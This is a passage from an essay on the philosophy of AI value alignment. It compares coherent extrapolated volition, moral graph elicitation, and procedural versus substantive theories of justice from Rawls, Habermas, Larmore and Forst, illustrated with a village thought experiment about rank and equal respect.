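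Yudkowsky counts extrapolated wishes as coherent when many people's strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. Intensity counts as well as numbers, and so does "more settled philosophy". He also makes it easier to block a change than to bring one about. For example, if our distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't grasp, that would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying it but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. He soon doubted whether these rules should be built into the first version, because a rule that demands wide agreement is hard to replace with a better one.

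The caution is sensible for a very powerful machine, and like the unanimity rule, it favours existing arrangements. If the villagers' extrapolated wishes about bowing differ, the machine leaves the matter open, so the bowing continues.

Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter standard than machines. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky says "different precautions apply" to a machine, which shouldn't carry out a wish that would kill Fred just because he insists. This is reasonable for deadly wishes, but for other wishes, Estlund's question of what makes the machine boss still needs an answer.

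### What the programmers must choose first

Yudkowsky wants the system to rewrite its own rules, or even shut down, if people's extrapolated wishes call for it. He prefers this to giving it a fixed list of moral principles, since the programmers may have chosen the wrong ones. But he writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Before the system can work out what rules humanity would prefer, the programmers have to define what counts as a person's volition, which desires to extrapolate and how far. He concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, though they might also converge.

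Designers of these methods also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with the billions of people now alive, so future generations, animals and the dead count only as far as living people would come to care about them. He suggests that our descendants may be horrified that we kept chimpanzees in cages. If he is right, the method would help the chimpanzees, but only because of what humans would wish.

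Yudkowsky gives programmers and everyone else equal standing, and he considers a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that Dennis should own the world. He replies that anyone who can't substitute their own name for Dennis's should want the programmers to ignore such claims. This reply rules out Dennis's claim but not the well-owner's proposal to count the founding families double, which doesn't name anyone. To reject that proposal, Yudkowsky needs the equal standing he started with, which is a substantive commitment he states openly.

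### Why full information doesn't choose

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) questions whether any correction has a special claim to be the right one. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. The view looks attractive partly because of cases like the diamond, in which the goal stays fixed and only a mistaken belief changes. Similarly, a robot built to make paperclips could become cleverer, and an engineer could check that its goal had not changed. Human beings have no such fixed goal, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that idealisation is supposed to make consistent. On this view, a person's values are whatever idealisation produces, so no one can test the process by asking whether it preserved them.

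Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her. She ought to be an egoist if her idealised self has read it, and ought not to be otherwise. Before reading it, she may call the conversion brainwashing, though afterwards she would call it insight. Carlsmith considers whether the facts, her idealised attitudes or her present attitudes could decide between the two descriptions.

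Supplying more facts is the most promising candidate for a correction that adds no values of its own, since someone with full information has nothing left to learn. But if facts can't tell a person what to want for its own sake, more facts won't either. A being with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers a universe of light bouncing between tiny machines to one of happy puppies, and can't explain why in terms that the present Carlsmith could follow. Designers often add other improvements, such as calmness, vivid imagination or empathy. Carlsmith questions the choice of calmness, asking "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" Each of these additions is a judgement about what makes a person better.

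Her idealised attitudes can't help her, because she would first need to know which idealisation to consult. It is also too easy for a procedure to produce people who approve of it. For example, brainwashing that turns someone into an egoist can also make them grateful for the brainwashing.

### One woman, two conclusions

The order in which someone learns things can by itself change the result. The young woman whose parents taught her that elders should decide for everyone has begun to doubt it. She wants to consider two kinds of evidence, the village's drought records and the tenants' accounts of their lives. Like many careful people, once she has formed a view, she changes it only as much as she must to account for what she learns next.

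| | Records first | Tenants first |
|---|---|---|
| First lesson | The elders' foresight twice saved the village, so experience should rule. | Having no say was itself an injury, so everyone should decide. |
| How she fits in the second | The tenants suffered because some elders were harsh. The village needs kinder elders. | The elders know a great deal about drought. Voters should ask their advice. |
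| Conclusion | Elders should decide. | Villagers should decide. |

She ends up with the same information both ways and has made no mistake of fact or logic. Reading everything again won't help, since each view already fits all of it. She could adopt a less conservative rule and reopen the whole question whenever she learns something, but then she might never reach a conclusion. The designer also has to choose how stubborn a reflective person should be.

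Yudkowsky could call this "spread" and have the machine wait for her to decide. That would be a fair response if the programmers had tried both orders, but if they had tried only one, they would have seen a clear and stable answer. Waiting also leaves decisions with whoever makes them now.

Carlsmith allows that many methods of correction may produce similar results, and that even partial agreement among a person's possible selves would deserve some weight. He thinks very few of those selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. It is reasonable to hope for such agreement in extreme cases, but the dispute between elders and voters is not an extreme case.

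### Correcting yourself by your own standards

One reply is that everybody judges corrections by their own present standards, and can prefer one correction to another without a neutral standard. Fred can say today that he wants to know where the diamond is. The young woman can say that she would trust her judgement more after talking to the tenants than after three nights without sleep. Their present standards are enough to rule out brainwashing.

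Carlsmith accepts something close to this. He says it is up to people how much authority to give to what various hypothetical selves would think, and that this choice creates their values as much as it discovers them. He also points out problems with relying on a person's present standards. She may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. If her standards for reflection are beyond question, she can't discover that they were mistaken. And it isn't obvious why a wish about her desires should always override the desires themselves, as Fred's wish overrode his hatred.

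The reply works best when a person chooses her own correction. It then rests on autonomy, and she can say so. But if the designer of an AI system that serves a whole village lets everyone choose their own correction, the owner may ask to reflect only with other owners. If the designer chooses one correction for everyone, he applies his standards to people who may not share them. Yudkowsky tries to avoid this by having the system extrapolate people as they wish it to, but the starting definition has to establish what they wish.

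### Interviewing people about what matters

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), researchers connected with the Meaning Alignment Institute, tried to improve on people's first answers by asking them for better ones. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must infer. They would rather write down what people care about in a form that anyone can inspect. Their method, moral graph elicitation, has four steps.

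First, a chatbot interviews each participant about how ChatGPT should answer a difficult question. If she replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks what good thing the rule protects. It may also ask her to describe a time she acted on the value, or someone she admires, and to say what she or that person paid attention to.

Second, the chatbot turns her answers into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. The list should contain only considerations that she sees as part of living well. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the quietness belongs on a card. The software merges cards that express the same value.

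Third, a language model writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising a person in distress. Participants say whether the character became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues define a new value as wiser than an old one if a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what was important in the old one or balances it with something else. When most participants agree that the character became wiser, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one.

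Fourth, the software ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages. In a common form of it,

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ score(u)/k(u),

where the sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, and k(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose participants judge curiosity wiser than discipline and wiser than rewards, and patience wiser than curiosity. Discipline and rewards score 0.15 each, curiosity scores 0.41 and patience 0.49. Curiosity has beaten two values and patience only one, but patience ranks first because it beat curiosity. This makes sense if wisdom carries over from one comparison to the next. Klingefjord and colleagues say the assumption seemed to hold for at least one step and needs more research.

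### What 500 Americans said

The 2024 trial used GPT-4 and 500 people chosen to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three cases: a Christian girl considering an abortion and asking what to do, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

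| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented | 89.1% |
| Thought their value had a fair place in the graph | 89% |
| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Learned something about others' values | 70.3% |

On questions about legitimacy, the method scored higher than two Polis deliberations that the researchers ran with 300 people each. These are good results for a quick online exercise, but they measure how people felt about the process. The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph. In an appendix, they also describe the 89% as the share who endorsed the winning value over their own, which is a stronger claim than saying their own value had a fair place.

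Klingefjord and colleagues report that their method ranked experts' values highly even though nobody had named the experts in advance. They tested this on 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of them. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This finding rests on only about 13 conversations. The researchers also had to decide who counted as an expert for the test. They chose women facing the decision, but people with different values might have chosen priests.

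Participants were also as likely to approve a card written for a different question as one written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise, but it could also mean that many of the cards were hard to disagree with.

### "Yes but only with fellow Christians"

One participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that abortion is murder. After several questions about her own life, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, saying that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to a false religion would violate her own. The chatbot answered that "each individual's beliefs and values are respected" and asked whether the card was right for her. She said no. When it asked about her own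 conversations with ChatGPT, she said yes, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her and took the card, and the transcript shows no change to the card's wording.

She had made a claim about what God requires of everyone, but the card recorded a preference for help with one's own faith. The highest-ranked value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", goes further in the same direction by stressing personal conscience. People who value autonomy will probably think this an improvement. But someone who rejects religious toleration could not put that view on a card, so the interview had a commitment to toleration built in before any participant spoke.

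The researchers' test for ideology raises a similar problem. They had a language model rate participants' first answers as more ideological if they included strong moral judgements about other people's lives. They then used the ratings to check whether more ideological participants felt as well represented as the others, and found no difference. But most demands for justice would get a high rating on this test, including a tenant's statement that nobody should have to bow for water.

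### A grammar for values

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Gabriel and Tessler, 2025) makes the moral graph part of a larger programme for aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them. They describe how a person's wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for a company and quarterly revenue for a market. To preserve what the person wanted, they propose "thick models of value", which, unlike bare preferences or free text, represent values with some of their structure and reasons.

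The paper groups such models by what they require. Some accept only considerations that are part of living well, or only norms tied to a real social practice. Others require values and norms to pass a basic test, such as whether people could justify them to one another. Others require each new value to improve on an old one, by repairing an error or reconciling two conflicting values. The moral graph combines the first and last of these requirements. The paper suggests uses ranging from personal assistants to AI negotiators and faster democratic regulation. However, it describes the 2024 trial again but reports no larger one, and it lists "still mostly theoretical" among the approach's problems.

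Edelman and colleagues agree with Carlsmith about corrected preferences. Economists who exclude choices made through addiction or ignorance have to decide what counts as addiction or full information, and they can't settle that from preferences alone. Edelman and colleagues advise openly acknowledging that the correction depends on such judgments. They compare thick models to a grammar, which limits how people can express values but doesn't determine which values they express.

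The comparison with English grammar is only partly convincing, because grammar lets a speaker say that every religion but hers is false, and the values card didn't. The paper says openly that designers must "take a stance" on what values are and describes its aim as pluralistic, which is franker than claiming neutrality. It also makes a judgement about the content of values, surely a correct one, when it treats the change from accepting slavery to believing in universal dignity as real progress that a good model should recognise.

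### How much of this is Taylor

Both papers cite Taylor repeatedly. Klingefjord and colleagues take their definition of values from his essay on human agency, in which people judge their options as higher or lower. They take the idea that a person can gain knowledge by moving from one moral view to another from *Sources of the Self*. Like Taylor, they think such a move can be justified by comparing the two views, without a universal rule. The idea of a more comprehensive value that balances two others comes from Ruth Chang. The lists of things to attend to come mostly from research on how people search among options.

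The cards meet one of Taylor's complaints because, unlike a click, they record what someone finds worthwhile in an answer. But the standards in strong evaluation hold whether or not a person cares about them, and a card records only what that person already notices. A landlord who has never noticed his tenants' shame won't list it. Other participants may correct this in the graph by ranking a kinder value above his, but only if they notice the shame themselves.

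The papers make little use of the upper layers of Taylor's account, the hypergoods and constitutive goods. For the Christian participant, God makes the other goods good. Her card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit her beliefs, and the consequences of abandoning them, but it doesn't mention God.

The idea of wisdom also builds in a preference for clarifying values over replacing them. To write a story, the language model first identifies something that both values were "really about". If a character decides that something quite different matters, the researchers call it a shift in focus and don't count it as a gain. Much moral learning does consist of seeing more clearly what one cared about all along. But an owner who comes to think his family's rank is worthless may have given up his old value rather than clarified it, and many people would call that wise.

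Stories could also be written to support either of the young woman's conclusions. She might learn that respect for elders was really about good decisions, which need everyone's voice, or that giving everyone a voice was really about good decisions, which need experience. Both are plausible gains in wisdom, and participants judge only the story they see. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that nobody yet knows by how much. Showing half the participants the reverse story would be a simple way to measure the effect.

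Taylor asked why someone with other aims should accept a procedure's verdict. The graph records the goods that participants name, but these goods don't give a person whose value ranks low a reason to defer to the top-ranked value. That reason has to come from the case for giving each participant an equal vote and from the researchers' view of wisdom. Much of the commitment to particular values is therefore in the interview script and the instructions for writing stories, which critics can at least read because the researchers published their code.

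The method helps least when one side's gain is the other's loss. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such conflicts to appear as circles of arrows. They found only one small circle in the trial and left it out of the ranking. For harder cases, they suggest a vote or separate models for different people. In the village, separate models would give the owner an assistant that respects his rank and the tenants one that tells them not to bow, but this would not settle how they should treat each other when they meet at the well.

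## Declaring equal respect openly instead of deriving it

Someone who designs a procedure for the village could announce that tenants and owners have an equal claim to respect, instead of trying to derive the tenants' standing from the rules of argument or from people's moral feelings. She could say that she built the procedure on this belief and that anyone who disagrees may argue with her. Taylor could no longer call her inarticulate, because she would have named the good. She would still have to explain what entitles her to bind the owner by a value he rejects.

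### Fair procedures and fair results

Rawls defended a theory of this openly substantive kind against Habermas in 1995, when they exchanged essays in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Habermas wanted Rawls to keep his conception of practical reason "free of substantive connotations", and complained that Rawls let liberal rights restrict what citizens could decide democratically. Gledhill (2011), in *Procedure in Substance and Substance in Procedure*, explains that Rawls replied that justice is never purely procedural, and that whether a procedure is just depends partly on whether its results are just.

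Suppose the village votes every spring on a rota for the well. Everyone has one vote and nobody cheats, but the owners' relatives are in the majority and always give the tenants the hours when the water is low. On Rawls's view, the tenants can still call the procedure unjust because of the outcomes it keeps producing.

Rawls took this point from the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who was answering Stuart Hampshire. Hampshire thought that people with different moralities would always disagree about fair results but could agree on fair procedures, such as hearing both sides. Cohen (1994), in *Pluralism and Proceduralism*, argues that if they can agree on a procedure, they can agree on principles of justice too. In his example, a religious minority that objects to the limits it lives under may say that a fair procedure is one that yields fair outcomes, and that the existing one doesn't. A designer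 who turns to procedures to avoid arguments about justice will therefore face the same arguments again.

In a later essay, "Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy" (1996), Cohen built some substantive values into deliberation itself. Citizens who deliberate as equals owe one another reasons the others could accept. A woman who believes that God requires her to pray at dawn can't accept "most of us dislike the noise" as a sufficient reason to stop. A ban on her prayers would fail this requirement even after a long discussion and an honest vote. Religious liberty is then part of democracy instead of a limit on it, but only because Cohen includes the equality of citizens in his definition of deliberation.

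Rawls made two further points against Habermas. First, Habermas himself expects reasonable results only from discussions that come close to ideal conditions, and those conditions have moral content. Second, a law can be legitimate because a parliament passed it properly, even if it is somewhat unjust. Rawls thought a society that cared only about legitimacy could pass worse and worse laws until its procedures no longer deserved respect.

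Habermas answered that Rawls had misunderstood the word "procedure". He meant a way of arguing that gives people grounds to think its results are rationally acceptable, not a neutral method of settling disputes. Gledhill thinks Habermas is right about the misunderstanding, but agrees with Rawls that the procedure has a substantive value in it, autonomy. Rawls and Habermas still disagree about whether separate principles should regulate the procedure or whether the participants can find everything they need in it. This matters to the tenants because they can appeal against the spring vote if there are separate principles to cite, but otherwise can only ask for a better discussion.

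### Respect before agreement

In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) argues that Rawls and Habermas both overlook the moral basis of their own theories. Both hold that citizens should live under principles they could all accept, and Larmore bases this requirement on respect for people. States can't exist without using force, so force can't always be wrong. But people can think and act on reasons, and a ruler who relies only on threats uses this ability just to frighten them. To respect people, those who enforce a rule must be able to justify it to them as well as to themselves.

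People look for common ground because they are already committed to equal respect, so they don't discover that commitment through the search. Larmore concludes that citizens must regard equal respect as binding whether or not they have agreed to it. It also defines the agreement they are looking for, which is what people would accept if they reasoned well and were committed to equal respect.

Habermas's principle (D) says that valid norms are those everyone concerned could agree to. He tried to support it by claiming that religious and metaphysical worldviews have lost their rational authority. Larmore replies that reasonable people still disagree about this. Even if Habermas were right, someone who had given up religion could organise politics around the greatest general welfare and ignore (D). Habermas also described citizens as founding their association by "recognizing one another as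 equals" and granting each other rights. Larmore points out that they must already recognise one another as equals before they can found such an association.

Larmore's conclusion is close to the weaker of Taylor's two claims, that discourse ethics in fact depends on equal respect. But Larmore treats respect as a minimal moral principle that people can share while disagreeing about the good life. He wants a constitution that both a devout traditionalist and someone who questions every tradition can live under. Taylor would doubt that respect can be separated so neatly from the good life.

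Larmore applies the requirement only to rules that somebody enforces. He thinks we may judge people by moral norms they would never accept, as long as we don't force them to comply. His argument therefore covers an AI system that decides who receives a state pension, because officials carry out its decisions. It applies less clearly to a chatbot that refuses to discuss dying, since the user can close the window.

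### A right to reasons

Rainer Forst, who defended Rawls against Benhabib, bases his theory on a broader principle, that every person has a moral right not to live under norms or institutions that nobody can adequately justify to her. In *The Right to Justification*, Forst (2012) says plainly that this foundation is substantive, not "neutral".

He uses two criteria to decide what counts as a justification. Under reciprocity, people may not refuse others what they claim for themselves, assume that others share their values, or appeal to "higher truths" that others don't share. Under generality, everyone affected must be able to share the reasons for a basic norm. The well-owner who wants his tenants to bow violates reciprocity both because he would not bow to them and because his reason is a belief about his family's rank that they have no reason to hold.

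Forst gives each person a veto over basic norms that fail these criteria, so the tenant can veto the bowing. The owner could block any change under the unanimity rule, but Forst lets him veto the abolition of bowing only if he has a reason that meets the same criteria.

Forst also objects to treating justice only as a question of who gets which goods, as if people just had to program "a giant distribution machine" correctly. If an AI system calculated exactly how much water each household should have, the tenants would no longer be thirsty, but they would only receive other people's decisions, with no power to demand reasons or take part in deciding. Forst thinks justice has to secure that power first.

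Forst denies that his theory rests on a conception of the good. He says justice is the principle that determines which freedoms and forms of equality are legitimate, not one value among others. Taylor could reply that this is nearly what he means by a hypergood. The disagreement is partly verbal, and Forst has at least made the commitment explicit. He also concedes that his procedure can't produce its own foundation. A theorist can only show that people who protest against injustice already rely on that foundation. This will impress a tenant who has protested, but it will be less persuasive to a young woman who thinks elders should decide and has never felt wronged by having no say.

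The four views condemn the spring rota for different reasons.

| | What comes before the vote | What it governs | What is wrong with the rota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Principles of justice | Society's basic institutions | It keeps producing unjust results |
| Cohen | The equality of citizens who deliberate | Democratic decisions | The majority has no reason the tenants could accept |
| Larmore | Respect for persons | Rules backed by force | The village enforces terms it can't justify to the tenants |
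| Forst | A right to justification | Norms, laws and social structures | The owners refuse the tenants what they claim for themselves |

### Fair treatment of claims

Iason Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling's proposal is the closest to Forst's among proposals for AI. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write a letter that will get a tenant out before winter. If developers have aligned the assistant with its user's intentions, it writes the letter. If they have told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, it has to help the landlord and avoid harming the tenant, but these instructions don't settle how much the tenant's interests count. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that both approaches are incomplete when a system affects several people. They also think developers have justified the approaches in the wrong way, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify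 a system's operation to the people it influences.

They propose to align AI systems with principles produced by fair processes. They expect such principles to cover the cases that the other approaches leave open and to vary sensibly with context. They start from a declared commitment to equal respect, because only someone who thinks the tenant is owed a justification will see the lack of one as a fault. This commitment covers everyone a system influences, so it would apply even to a chatbot that nobody had to obey. Larmore's commitment was narrower and concerned only rules backed by force.

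A commitment to equal respect does not determine who runs the process. Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, admires Gabriel's work but finds that Gabriel largely sets aside the question of who controls the procedures. He thinks the approach would succeed if the people in charge were fairly benign. In OpenAI's survey, the company's own reviewers decided which public proposals to adopt, so a participant who distrusted the reviewers had little protection.

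Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic about current methods. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), they argue that crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement, because none gives people good epistemic or political reasons to accept a system's morally controversial outputs. An epistemic reason would be evidence that the output is right, while a political reason would support accepting it even if one thought it wrong, as the loser of a fair election accepts the result.

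Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about assisted dying and finds its answer immoral. Learning that most raters liked the answer would give her little evidence that they were right. She also took no part in a process that could give the raters authority over her. Publishing the principles behind the answer would help her criticise it, but wouldn't by itself give her a reason to defer to them. This objection raises the standard that a fair process would have to meet, but it doesn't refute Gabriel and Keeling, who also criticise current approaches. If a company declares equal respect but then trains on its raters' clicks, its method doesn't put that value into practice.

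### Categories that nobody voted on

Even a well-run consultation can start too late. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that AI systems determine what counts as real and what can be measured before the people affected have any standing to object. Mushkani calls the result "ontological flattening". Designers reduce a contested idea, such as safety, to a restricted category or score that leaves out the disagreement about it. They treat the score as neutral and give the people affected no effective way to challenge it.

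One of Mushkani's examples is a two-year project with 30 community organisations to train an image generator on what makes public spaces inclusive. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and safety. They then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and training used majority votes to decide which image in a pair was better. The trained model's images won more often than the original model's, but many comparisons remained neutral. A neutral answer may mean that two considerations balance, or that nobody can see from a picture whether a square is safe at night. Mushkani worries that forcing such answers into a preference loses what the participants were trying to convey.

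In another project, researchers trained a model on ratings of 60 places on 20 streets, then applied it to about 45,000 street images. Someone on a street outside those 20 might find that the model scored it as unwelcoming. She could perhaps dispute the score, but would find it much harder to dispute what "inclusive" means.

Both examples come from Mushkani's own related studies, and he uses them to illustrate how flattening happens, not to measure how common it is. His proposed audit has not been validated. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers, though. The village could declare equal respect and have software allocate the same number of litres to each person. If the software records only litres, there will be no record of the bowing.

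Mushkani accepts that computers need simplification. He thinks it acceptable when its purpose is limited, the designers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people affected can appeal or demand a revision. These conditions would apply equal respect to the choice of categories as well as to the vote. They also depend on the view that the people affected ought to have this power, which is the value in dispute when a community rejects equality.

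### A valley that never asked for equality

Imagine a valley where each family has a hereditary rank, and most people, including many of low rank, think this is right. A company offers them an assistant that treats everyone as an equal and says so in its published principles. The elders reply that they don't share this value.

The company can't defend its commitment by saying that it was honest about it. An owner who openly says that his family is worth more than others has also declared a substantive commitment, but that gives nobody a duty to bow. Declaring a value lets people examine it, but it doesn't show that the value is correct or that anyone may impose it.

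Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, says that the doctrines of autocrats and of fundamentalists who reject democracy are "politically unreasonable" and that "nothing more need be said". Forst, in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View*, interprets Rawls as using his conception of justice itself to determine which doctrines are reasonable. This doesn't entitle a democracy to persecute people who hold unreasonable doctrines, because Rawls thinks the same principles of justice determine how far to tolerate any doctrine, reasonable or not. But he expects people who reject democracy to keep to its constitution only as a modus vivendi, for as long as it suits them.

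This gives the elders no reason they could accept. Larmore looks for the agreement people would reach if they were committed to equal respect, so he doesn't owe such a reason to the elders, who lack that commitment, even though they too can think and act on reasons. He has to replace their actual answer with one corrected by the value they reject. Larmore accepts something like this when he says that the authority of respect doesn't come from agreement. Equal respect can't be justified to everyone in the way it requires every enforced rule to be.

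There is still a case for imposing part of it. Suppose a young woman of low rank leaves the valley to avoid a marriage, and her uncle asks the assistant to find her. Refusing would reduce his power over her, while helping would take away her control of her own life. These losses differ in kind, and one needn't be neutral between them. But this doesn't justify lecturing her mother, who is content with her rank and has asked for a recipe. The case for refusing to help enforce ranks is much stronger than the case for trying to change what people believe about them.

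### Agreement for different reasons

In "Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights" (1999), Taylor hoped that people with different moral or religious outlooks could agree on norms without accepting each other's reasons for them. He borrowed Rawls's term for this kind of agreement, "overlapping consensus". One of his examples is a reforming movement among Buddhists in Thailand. Its members support democracy and human rights because they are committed to nonviolence and believe that everyone must take responsibility for their own enlightenment. A Western lawyer might support the same rights because she believes in the dignity of the individual.

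Taylor thought this kind of agreement might come before mutual understanding, though it would remain fragile if understanding never followed. His proposal fits his criticism of Habermas, because people keep the goods that move them and nobody has to separate justice from the good life before joining in.

The elders could accept much on these terms. They may believe that high rank brings a duty to protect, so that letting a tenant go thirsty disgraces an owner. They may think their ancestors forbade forced marriage. An equal vote is harder to accept because it contradicts their belief about who should rule. Bashir discusses a similar case, the Chinese idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), in which, according to the philosopher Yuk Hui, government gets its legitimacy from harmony with the cosmos. Someone with this view might agree that rulers must relieve famine and listen to complaints,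 yet see no reason why counting votes should give a ruler authority. Hampshire expected people to agree on procedures and disagree about results, but here they might agree on results and disagree about procedures.

People can also agree on the wording of a norm but disagree about what it means. Bashir imagines a European social democrat and an Islamic scholar who both want AI systems to filter prohibited speech but define that speech differently. A developer who recorded their support for "filtering harmful speech" would have a consensus only until the two disagreed about a specific case, such as a cartoon.

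An overlapping consensus also requires a declared value. Someone has to decide that the agreement should be unforced and that the young woman's reasons count as well as her uncle's. Taylor openly wants unforced agreement. The elders may prefer to speak for the whole valley, and a developer who consults only them may find a consensus that most people there had no part in.

### Letting people choose the procedure

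The company could avoid choosing for the valley by asking its people which procedure they want. But it would then need a procedure for choosing the procedure, and another for choosing that one. Voting on the procedure may not help either. In the end-of-life ballots, plurality chose policy A, the runoff chose C and the Borda count chose B. If the same hundred people voted on the rules, and each preferred a rule for the policy it would select, the result could again depend on how the votes were counted.

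| Number of people | Ranking of policies | Ranking of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C | Plurality, Borda, runoff |
| 35 | C, B, A | Runoff, Borda, plurality |
| 25 | B, C, A | Borda, runoff, plurality |

If they decide by plurality, plurality wins with 40 votes. If they use a runoff, Borda is eliminated and the runoff rule beats plurality by 60 to 40. If they use a Borda count, Borda wins with 125 points, against 95 for the runoff and 80 for plurality. Each rule wins when it is the one used to decide, and the same would happen at every higher level.

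One way to stop the regress is to look for a stable rule, meaning one that would survive a vote held under it. Stability is useful because people are unlikely to abide by the results of a rule they would replace as soon as they could. But all three rules here are stable, so stability doesn't help in choosing between them. Nor does it help in deciding who may vote. If only the owners vote on admitting the tenants, they may well keep the vote to themselves every year.

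People might choose a rule more fairly behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they wouldn't know which side they would be on. But Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recalls that the economist John Harsanyi used a similar device and reached a different result. If a person has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises her expected utility, she will choose utilitarian principles. Rawls thinks the parties behind his veil would instead protect basic liberties and the worst off. The device leaves open how much risk a chooser should accept. And people have a reason to use the veil only if they already think rank and wealth shouldn't influence the choice.

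Declaring a value stops the regress more directly. The designer says that everyone affected will have an equal say because they are owed equal respect, and she doesn't put that claim to a vote. Larmore would approve of this approach. The drawback is that it closes the question that someone who rejects equal respect would want to argue about first. Equal respect also leaves much undecided, including whether people with more at stake should have extra votes and whether to count votes by plurality or Borda.

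Under revision over time, a community starts with whatever rules it has and changes them as people discover what is wrong with them. Gledhill finds this idea in Habermas, for whom a procedure is fair because people can use it to question its own assumptions. Mushkani's rights of appeal would similarly let people question an AI system's categories. This is probably the most practical answer, because people can start using a procedure before it is perfect.

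The first rules still matter, because they determine who can change them. Suppose a hundred villagers may amend the rules by a two-thirds majority, and 40 of them belong to owning families. The 60 tenants are seven votes short of the 67 they need. A simple majority rule would help them, but it would also let a future majority abolish the right to propose amendments. To prevent that, the village has to protect some rights from amendment, such as each person's right to object and be heard. The village is then declaring a value again, although a smaller one than a complete theory of justice. Everything else, including the voting rule, can remain open to amendment.

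### Choosing the values directly

If the designer must choose one value directly, she may wonder why she shouldn't choose the rest directly too. Before the American Civil War, Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the settlers of each new territory to decide whether to allow slavery, so that national politics could avoid the moral question. In *Political Liberalism*, his 1994 review of Rawls's book, Michael Sandel asks how a political liberal can oppose slavery, and so reject Douglas's position, without presupposing a comprehensive moral view. Rawls can answer that slavery violates the free and equal standing of citizens, so a political agreement to allow it would be unacceptable. That is a good answer, and it relies on a moral judgement that no vote by a territory's settlers could overturn.

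Choosing values directly can also protect those who have no vote, such as infants, animals and future people. Critics know whom to blame and what to attack. The developer also doesn't have to pretend that prejudice becomes acceptable when enough raters share it. Neuman points out that popularity doesn't make a discriminatory policy just, but that people may accuse a model that resists a common prejudice of failing to represent human values. A developer who has openly chosen equality can accept that accusation, because she never promised to represent the prejudice.

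But most disputes are not like the one over slavery. The three policies on end-of-life care all have decent and thoughtful supporters. A developer who believes in A may be right, but she can't show this to the people who prefer C, and she may be as confident as earlier generations were about things we now find appalling. Patients of a mistaken doctor can consult another, but if the developer of a widely used assistant is mistaken, millions of people receive the same advice, and many of them won't know that anyone made a choice.

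Neuman adds that a model that consistently appeals to rights, tolerance and inclusion may be expressing the outlook of modern educational and technological institutions. That outlook may be defensible, but calling it unbiased treats one historical morality as the neutral standard for judging the others. Choosing values directly carries this risk as much as any procedure does, because a developer surrounded by people who share her values may not notice that she has chosen them.

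The case for choosing a value directly is therefore strongest when objecting to that value amounts to demanding power over someone else, as with the uncle who wants to find his niece. It is weaker for the dying patient and her doctor, who may accept each other as equals and still disagree about what the assistant should tell her. A developer who imposed policy A on them could not justify it by citing their equality, because people who believe in equality just as firmly support B or C.
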